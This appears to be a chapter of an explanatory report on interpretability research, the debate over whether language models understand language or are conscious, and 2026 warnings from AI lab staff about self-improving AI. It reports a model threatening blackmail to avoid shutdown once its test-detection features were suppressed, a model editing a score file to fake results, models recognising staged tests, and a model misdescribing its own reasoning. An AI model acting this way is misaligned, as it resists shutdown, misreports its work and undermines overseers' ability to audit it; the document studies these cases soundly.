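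The last meaning of "understand" is being able to explain how a model produced a single answer. Bowman wrote in early 2023 that no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers "often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output". This wording implies that researchers can now sometimes do so, which fairly reflects the progress made in between.

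### Who admits to what

Altman told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the following year. His remark applies to the procedures in a model's weights and the reasons for its particular answers, but not to whether OpenAI can predict what its next model will do.

Axios paraphrases Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, without quoting him. It reports that he and most of the other company heads argue that people will learn to understand these machines better and find ways to control them. In saying so, they concede that current understanding is incomplete, but much more vaguely than Altman or Amodei did. Axios also writes that the companies don't know exactly "why or how" their models work, and that none of them disputes this. That claim is too broad, because the companies know a great deal about how they designed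 and trained the models.

| | Bowman, 2023 | Altman, 2024 | Amodei, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Known, but developers rarely publish the latest methods | Not mentioned | Known | Known, but companies share little about their data |
| Procedures in the weights | No satisfactory way to describe them | Not solved | Poorly understood, with recent progress | Poorly understood |
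| Abilities of the next model | Mostly unpredictable | Not mentioned | Harmful behaviour is hard to predict | Sometimes unpredictable |
| Reason for one answer | No satisfactory way to find it | Not solved | Unknown in detail, with a few cases traced | Often impossible to trace |

The last column is the best evidence that the admission is more than one executive's opinion. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* before publication. A reviewer doesn't have to agree with every sentence, but any of these companies could have objected to the claim that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". Bowman also presented his points as views reasonably widely shared among the researchers developing the models.

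### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, produced some individual answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model was too tangled to read directly, so they used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more readable substitute, built from 30 million features, for part of the network, and for each prompt drew a graph of which features influenced which others.

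Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or swapped features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. For example, when the model gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

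They used the same method to find out how the model adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude's network does something else, along two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

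The model needs both paths to produce the answer. An estimate near 92 is also consistent with 91 or 94, and a last digit of 5 is also consistent with 85 or 105. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which the model outputs.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but they found that it had used the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, whatever method it used. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1.

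A model's account of itself is poor evidence about how it works. Axios illustrated the mystery by asking ChatGPT how well its makers understood it, but the reply it printed is useful evidence mainly because a person at OpenAI had first confirmed that it was accurate.

The researchers also found the feature for "6 plus 9" in places where nobody had asked for a sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. It would be very hard to guess, without looking inside the model, that it uses the same feature for citations and arithmetic.

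Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also chose the prompts, many of them a single short sentence, and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. The figure therefore doesn't mean that they would have a one-in-four chance of explaining what a model did during a long day of programming.

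They were equally careful about safety. They warned of a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would be only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 an overlapping team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which presents a method for finding concepts that the network could put into words, whether or not it ever does. This is a narrower aim than recovering every step behind an answer.

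At each layer of the network, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how a small change in h would alter the state at the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get a table of effects, J. They can then compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's table for turning its final state into a score for every word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On average, this state tends to make the model say the words near the top of the list at some point. Averaging filters out links that exist only in one context. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

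The lens can show steps that never appear in the text. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a prompt that asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Whether this amounts to understanding what a spider is remains a separate dispute.

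These patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active of them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. So researchers can use the lens to study a small part of the network that seems to matter a lot for reasoning, but most of the rest remains unexplained.

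It has also produced evidence about the blackmail experiments that Bengio described to Canada's parliament. Sceptics suspected that models were responding to an obviously staged story. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never attempted blackmail in that test, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

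The sceptics were right that the network detects that the scenario is staged, but here this seems to have made the model behave better, which makes such tests less reliable. Anthropic cautiously concludes that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising the test. But switching off a group of patterns may also disturb the network in other ways, so the altered model may not behave exactly as the original would in the same situation in real life.

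Another example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. Anthropic treats this as a sign of intent, but a single word can't show that. The word might reflect a plan to deceive, or the network might just be classifying what the text contains, as it does when the lens shows "ERROR" for a bug in someone else's code. Either would be a good reason for an auditor to look more closely.

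Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two call the discovery an important step towards interpretability. Recalling the addition experiment, they note that people also make up false explanations of their own mental processes. A third commentator, Google DeepMind's head of language model interpretability, Neel Nanda, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, which matters because few outsiders can examine Claude's.

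Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens in its basic form can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic adds that nobody knows what determines which concepts enter this part of the network.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

With less than three months to go until 2027, the published results show that interpretability can detect some model problems, but not that it can "reliably detect most model problems". The tampering with the score file was a real problem in a commercial model, and the lens also showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to sabotage code. Nobody knows how many problems the tools missed, so these successes don't establish a detection rate.

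The word "most" also makes Anthropic's goal weaker than it seems. A company could meet the goal and still have good reason to distrust a clean scan. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and a scan finds the flaw in half of those 20 and never raises a false alarm. Ninety models pass, and ten of them are flawed, so a model with a clean scan has an 11% chance of having a serious flaw. If the scan found 95% of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 1%.

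Amodei described a kind of experiment that could measure how often interpretability tools help find flaws in a model. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. If researchers repeated this with a hundred different flaws, they could count how many the tools helped find. The count might still overstate how well the tools work, since planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

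### Whether the mathematics leaves anything to explain

Some people object that there is no mystery, because a language model is a series of multiplications and additions, its developers have every number, and anyone with enough patience could calculate its output by hand.

All of this is true, and it is a useful reply to anyone who thinks something magical is going on. But a model with 100 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 50 trillion multiplications. A person who checked one every second would finish in about 1.6 million years, and would still not know whether the model had refused someone a loan because of their income or their postcode. Amodei makes a similar point about snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

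The addition example is the clearest answer to this objection. Anthropic had every weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the day it finished training the model, and could have repeated the calculation of 36 + 59 as often as it liked, but its researchers still had to discover the two paths the model uses to add the numbers.

Bowman wrote, more pessimistically, that the calculation is so large that any attempt at a precise explanation of a model's behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". Lindsey and colleagues partly agree, since they found that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. But a useful explanation can leave a lot out, just as a mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing the path of every molecule of petrol. A simplified explanation of a model may still leave out the part that causes the harm, and nobody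 yet has a good way to check that it hasn't.

Not knowing how a model works is a reason to be less confident in general, including about the claim that the model is harmless. The objection is right that it is not evidence that the model is conscious or has secret plans.

### Whether talk of mystery excuses the companies

A different complaint is that "nobody understands it" is a convenient thing for a company to say. Critics of the 2023 pause letter had already argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to blame the machine for harms instead of its maker. It seems even easier to blame a machine that nobody understands.

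Bengio and colleagues write that the difficulty of explaining outputs makes it harder to assign liability when an AI system causes harm. They also give other reasons that have nothing to do with science. Responsibility is divided among the developer, the firms that build products on the model, and the users. Companies also don't publish everything they know about their training data, their internal tests and the safety problems they found. A company can publish this information, or a government can require it to, without any new discovery about neural networks.

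Different kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse. Axios, for example, wrote of the blackmail tests that Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue". Anthropic couldn't explain what happened inside the network, but it knew a lot about the cause in the ordinary sense, since the model made the threat during Anthropic's own safety test, in response to fictional emails. Similarly, a company that has measured how often its model gives dangerous medical advice can't plead ignorance when a customer receives some, even if nobody can explain that particular reply.

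Ignorance doesn't normally excuse people who choose to risk others' safety. If a dog bites a child, its owner is still to blame, even though nobody understands the canine brain. If anything, a company that sells a product it can't explain has a stronger duty to test it, to limit what it can do, and to pay for the damage. The mortgage example already works this way, because the lender can't use a model it can't explain.

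Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. But in the same essay he argued against requiring companies to scan their models, at least at that stage, and preferred "light-touch" rules on disclosure. He thought the science was too young for a law to specify what a scan should involve. That is a fair argument against mandatory scans, but it doesn't count against making companies liable for the harm their models do, since a court can establish that a customer was hurt without knowing which of the model's internal features were active at the time.

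## Whether language models understand what they say

Anthropic's researchers can find a representation of "spider" inside Claude, but they can't say whether the model understands what a spider is. The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any word means. Geoffrey Hinton believes that language models understand sentences much as people do. Better models have weakened some of the sceptics' arguments, but test scores can't settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about what "understand" means.

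### The octopus test

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning links form to something outside language, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate. In their notation,

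M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. The meaning relation M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. "Open the window!", for example, goes with the wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from e back to i.

Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning links words to things that are not words.
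2. Training on text alone gives a model words and nothing else.
3. Words alone don't carry enough information to show what they are linked to.

A model trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

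The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may accept this, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus can't tell her anything useful.

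The story supports the third premise less well than it seems, because this octopus has read only two people's chat. If A and B had spent years discussing bears and knots, the octopus might have given good advice by the same methods. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that learned general rules for composing replies wouldn't have to memorise the replies.

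Bender and Koller's example from programming is more convincing. Suppose a model has read all the code on a public website but has never seen what any program does when it runs. It would be absurd to expect the model to run a program correctly. They agree that this test is unfair and say that this is their point, because the training data leave out what the test requires.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, added an account of why fluent text fools people. Whenever we read, we imagine somebody who wrote the words and guess what they were trying to tell us. We can't easily stop doing this when the writer is a machine that isn't trying to tell us anything. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without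 any reference to meaning". (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that people's habit of reading meaning into fluent text can cause harm. It cites a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. A garbled translation might have made the police suspicious of the software. But we can't tell from this habit whether a model understands, because we also read meaning into text by people, who usually understand what they write.

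### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument on the other side in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4. In a conversation with Huang at an Nvidia conference, summarised in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal who committed the crime. The next word is the criminal's name, and to predict it a reader has to have followed the clues. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, "the more it understands it" (Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

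He was arguing against the third premise. In his view, text is a "projection of the world", as a shadow is of an object, and a network that predicts text well enough must recover something about the world. His evidence was that networks trained only on text can correctly rate red as more like orange than like blue. He said that information about how things look leaks slowly into text, and that a network trained on trillions of words can pick up a lot of it.

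Bender and Koller had already accepted that networks learn which words are similar, and called this only a weak reflection of meaning. They have a point, since a network could know how all the colours relate to one another without being able to pick out red. The same could be true of a person blind from birth, but it would be odd to say she has no idea what "red" means.

The criminal's name is only one word in a detective novel of 80,000 words, so a model could be very bad at solving murders and still have an excellent average score for prediction. Training would therefore do very little to teach it to follow the clues. The model might also guess the name from conventions of the genre, for example by picking the least likely suspect. Sutskever is probably right that near-perfect prediction of unfamiliar novels would require something like detective work, but this doesn't show that any particular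 model does it.

Hinton bases his case on the theory that a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words in sentences, as the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* outlines. In 1985 he built a tiny language model to show how somebody might learn such meanings. It turned each word into a set of active features, which interacted to predict the features of the next word. The model stored no sentences, yet it could correctly complete some that it had not been trained on. Today's models do this on a vast scale, so Hinton says they are "not just autocomplete".

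He goes further and calls language models the best model we have of how people understand language. His main reason, quoted in R&D World, is that the rival theory, based on symbolic rules, never worked. That is a good argument against the rival theory, but people might use neither method. People certainly learn from far less text than language models do. Sutskever estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, perhaps a thousandth of what a large model is trained on.

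Children also seem to need more than words. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which babies learning English could distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after playing briefly with a Mandarin speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. This suggests that language models don't learn as children do, though a machine might gain the same knowledge in another way.

### What would count as evidence

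Bender and Koller named tests that a model trained only on text should fail, such as running a program or pointing to the cute dog in a photograph. But they were less willing to treat success as evidence against their view. Some researchers were training translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no matched translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

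Sutskever could account for models' failures in a similar way. He told Huang that models already had many abilities, including some reasoning, and that the remaining problem was how reliably they used them. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both dismiss any result that counts against their view, sceptics by calling a success a trick and enthusiasts by calling a failure a lapse.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a case in which researchers did make progress. Mitchell is the computer scientist who sided with LeCun at the Munk Debate. A model called BERT read a short argument for letting people who have committed felonies vote, with the example of someone who stole a car at 17. It then had to choose which statement fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it isn't. BERT did nearly as well as people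 on questions like this. But a group of researchers noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The same method would improve Sutskever's example. Someone could alter one clue in an unpublished detective novel so that a different suspect is guilty, and see whether the model's answer changes. A model that relied on genre conventions would name the same suspect both times.

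Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Is it a category error to speak of understanding here at all, because a text predictor isn't the kind of thing that can understand?
- Do the models build something like human concepts, meaning internal models of things and their causes?
- If they don't, could enormous systems of correlations do everything that human understanding does, and would that be a new kind of understanding?

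The first question is philosophical. Researchers can investigate the second by altering test questions and by looking inside the network, though the evidence from inside the network is mixed so far. Anthropic's researchers found that a model used an intermediate step representing Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, as a real concept of the state would require, but their method gave little insight into most prompts. The third question is partly about whether to use the word "understanding", and Mitchell and Krakauer are inclined to use it broadly. They suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, suited to different problems than human understanding is.

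### Predictions that later models have overtaken

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it complete the sentence five times. Its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". This was already wrong when they presented the paper. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 a few weeks earlier, and that model could reliably add two-digit numbers even though it was trained only to predict text.

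They also asked GPT-2 what to do about a bear when you have only sticks. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and would be able to discuss a coconut catapult at length, all without storing infinitely many replies.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has also turned out to be a poor description of what happens inside a network. Claude uses the same internal feature for "6 plus 9" when it does a sum and when it works out the year of a journal volume, which is quite unlike stitching together word sequences it has seen before.

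Mitchell and Krakauer listed abilities that come with human concepts and that they thought the models of 2022 mostly lacked. One was acting on the world to test a hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra has to do something like that to work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games, and it does it well, though only in simple artificial worlds. Another was explaining one's understanding to others. The evidence supports the sceptics more strongly on this ability, since Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described a different one.

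More importantly, the second premise is no longer true. Developers now train many models on pictures as well as text, and post-training adds feedback from people and from running code. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with this kind of extra data might learn some meaning. So even if their reasoning is correct, it doesn't show that current models understand nothing. That conclusion needs a new argument, perhaps that a machine can't understand without a body, or without needs of its own.

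### What the builders call their models

Researchers who agree about what models can do still describe them very differently. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a team at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI. The early, text-only model they tested could write code that drew a recognisable unicorn. When they deleted the horn from the code and scrambled the coordinates, the model put the horn back on the head. This is a better test than most because the altered drawing wasn't on the internet. But the team admitted that their approach was informal and that they hadn't explained how GPT-4 did what it did.

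Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award with Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, took nearly the opposite view in a podcast interview in September 2025. He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, rather than what will happen. In his view, people have a model of the world, and a language model imitates them without having one. Sutskever had disputed a related claim in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system that learns to predict people only seems unable to surpass them.

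Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that developers are building ghosts, not animals. These systems come from imitating documents that people have left online, rather than from evolution. In a speech that month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine.

Clark was mainly warning that models behave in ways their makers don't expect, though his word sounds like a claim about inner life. Karpathy used "ghost", an equally eerie word, partly to stop people assuming that a model is like an animal. All of these remarks could be true of a model that feels nothing.

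### Remarks on consciousness

Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands language. A mouse is presumably conscious without understanding language, and a machine might understand language without being conscious. Sutskever tweeted on 9 February 2022 that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He gave no reasons in the tweet.

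Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London replied that Sutskever's claim was true in the sense that "a large field of wheat is slightly pasta" (Cuthbertson, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence networks may already be 'slightly conscious', claims expert*). His point is fair, since an ingredient isn't a small amount of the finished dish. LeCun answered "Nope" and said that consciousness would need a kind of overall design that no current network had, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* Futurism quotes a critic who called the tweet a "sales pitch" for OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, an MIT researcher, defended Sutskever.

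That June, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google later fired him. Miles Brundage of OpenAI said the episode was a wake-up call about how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, but he didn't think OpenAI's statements had added to the confusion. Fortune (2022) reports that Bender replied sharply.

Sutskever was more careful in April 2023. In Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023), he proposed an experiment. Researchers would train an AI system on carefully chosen material about balls, castles and toys, with no mention of consciousness, and then describe consciousness to it. He would find it convincing if the system said that it had been feeling the same thing all along but hadn't known how to put it, and went on to talk about it correctly.

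This design is clever because it addresses the main reason to distrust what current models say about themselves, which is that they were trained on many descriptions of human feelings. Nobody can run the test yet, because it needs a system that learns from far less data. It might also give a false positive if the system had learned to agree with its teachers.

Hinton said of AI models in mid-2026, "I believe they're already conscious," according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He no longer qualifies the claim with words like "slightly". His main argument is that models sometimes notice that researchers are testing them, and the researchers then write that the model was "aware" of the test. In everyday speech, he says, being aware means being conscious.

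The observation is sound, and Anthropic found words such as "fake" inside Claude during a staged test. But "aware" can mean either that a system detects something and acts on it, as a phone does when its battery runs low, or that noticing feels like something to the system. Hinton needs evidence of the second but has evidence only of the first. Marcus objects in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does* that a model's statements are mimicry and do not report its internal states. Claude's false account of how it adds supports him, but people, who are conscious, also give false accounts of how they think.

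Hinton doesn't conclude that machines should have the same standing as people. LBC's *AI has achieved consciousness, says 'Godfather' of tech* quoted him as saying that he eats cows because he cares more about people than about cows, and that people should stay in charge.

### Two surveys

Hinton is in a minority on consciousness, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asking whether some model "trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources", could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of the 480 people who answered agreed and 49% disagreed.

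The question closely matches Bender and Koller's claim, which half of the respondents rejected. But the question is about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could reject the claim and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything, or accept it and think that a model with a camera could understand language. The survey was done before ChatGPT came out, so the split may be different now.

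Respondents also had to predict their colleagues' answers. They greatly overestimated how many believed that larger models could solve real-world problems, and how many found the standard tests useful. They underestimated support for ideas from linguistics and other sciences. People inside the field thought it was more enthusiastic about scale than it was, so an outsider who relies on interviews and tweets could easily make the same mistake.

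Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults chosen to represent the country. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems have subjective experience now, but more likely than not that they will by the end of the century. So most researchers seem to disagree with Hinton about today's models without thinking his idea absurd. The researchers probably have no special expertise in consciousness, and both groups said that identifying subjective experience in a machine would take people from several disciplines.

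Both groups also wanted developers to adopt safeguards now, and agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should have moral responsibilities and be held accountable. Their agreement on accountability is surprising, because having experiences isn't enough to make anyone responsible, which is why we don't hold babies or dogs accountable for the damage they do.

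## Warnings from inside the laboratories in 2026

In 2026, laboratory employees warned about AI systems doing more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Their warnings don't depend on whether a language model understands anything or has feelings. Anthropic wrote in June that this trend was heading towards recursive self-improvement, in which people no longer drive each step. The company said the industry hadn't reached that point, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

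Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. It pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Employees of Anthropic and its rivals took up the subject a month later.

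### The July letter

By 29 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the total had passed 1,300 by early September. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said that nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress, but that there is a real risk that systems will improve faster than people can understand or control them. They argued that society may therefore need a way to gain time, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

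Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers want somebody to develop a way to slow AI progress, but they don't specify when it should be used. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* described them as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown, which is more than they asked for. A person who thought runaway progress quite unlikely could sign as a precaution. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter.

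The signers also didn't specify the tools. The most important one would presumably be a way to check that a rival had slowed down too, because a company that can't check has to assume the rival hasn't.

This letter is more notable for who signed it than for what it requested. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter of 2023. This time the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Anthropic (Jared Kaplan), the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. As with the earlier letters, we can't tell from the names what share of employees agreed.

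Seventy-six signers added personal comments, which varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do and still found the recent pace a shock. His colleague Laura Weidinger wanted people to introduce AI as deliberately as its importance deserves, and didn't mention catastrophe in her comment. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, mainly wanted time to study how AI changes society.

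John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase about its one-sentence statement in 2023. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced it in a series of posts on X. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the posts at length. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither was acting responsibly.

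He wrote, in his most widely shared sentence, that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Coxon's own posts limit the first claim. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well, so he can't have meant that everyone who builds AI is equally frightened. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had spent three years in the industry but only four months at Anthropic. He therefore had little time to observe the company where he found the most fear. The word "could" is also compatible with almost any probability above zero.

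The claim about private fears is harder to check because he named nobody. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic had used the phrases "crunch time" and "endgame" and thought the next year or two would be decisive. That shows urgency, but people also talk about crunch time before a product launch, and we can't tell from these phrases how likely his colleagues think extinction is.

Gizmodo notes that Coxon said he wasn't revealing any secret about what the industry's leaders believe. This is consistent with the rest of what he said if what leaders say in public and in private differs mostly in tone. Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and a person can give such a figure calmly to a reporter and with dread to a friend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also pointed out that others had already given much the same warning.

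Coxon made fewer accusations against Anthropic than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon claimed that the safety work at both companies was inadequate under so much pressure, not that it was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

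He said on CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, because the worst that current models can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. That date is soon enough for people to check his forecast, although he said only that this "could" happen.

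Coxon was more hopeful about remedies. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes him as saying that the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made agreements between American laboratories more viable. He thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered publicly. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate of the probability above 10% within the next decade. Hinton declined to call that estimate unreasonable on *Newsnight*. Hubinger said Anthropic was doing what it could, but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. He also said that current models are not an extinction threat,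 a point many reports left out.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon less closely than his first sentence suggests. Coxon's deadline was the end of this decade, while Hubinger's period runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times confused the two when it reported that the researchers gave more than a 10% chance "this decade". If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. He may well assign a smaller share to the first few years, since he thinks present models are harmless in this respect. However, he said "above 10%" without saying how far above.

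Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His claim contradicts the idea that only junior idealists worry. But he gave no figures, and senior people at Anthropic include its founders, who started the company because they were worried.

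Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, also supported Coxon. He said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his job to think about how to stop it.

Just after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Paul Christiano said there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He also said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*. "Meaningful" is vaguer than the percentages he gave in 2023, so one can't tell whether his estimate has gone up, but he seems to think it could happen sooner than he thought then.

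News reports tended to treat these statements as one warning, but they differ in what might happen, by when and how likely it is:

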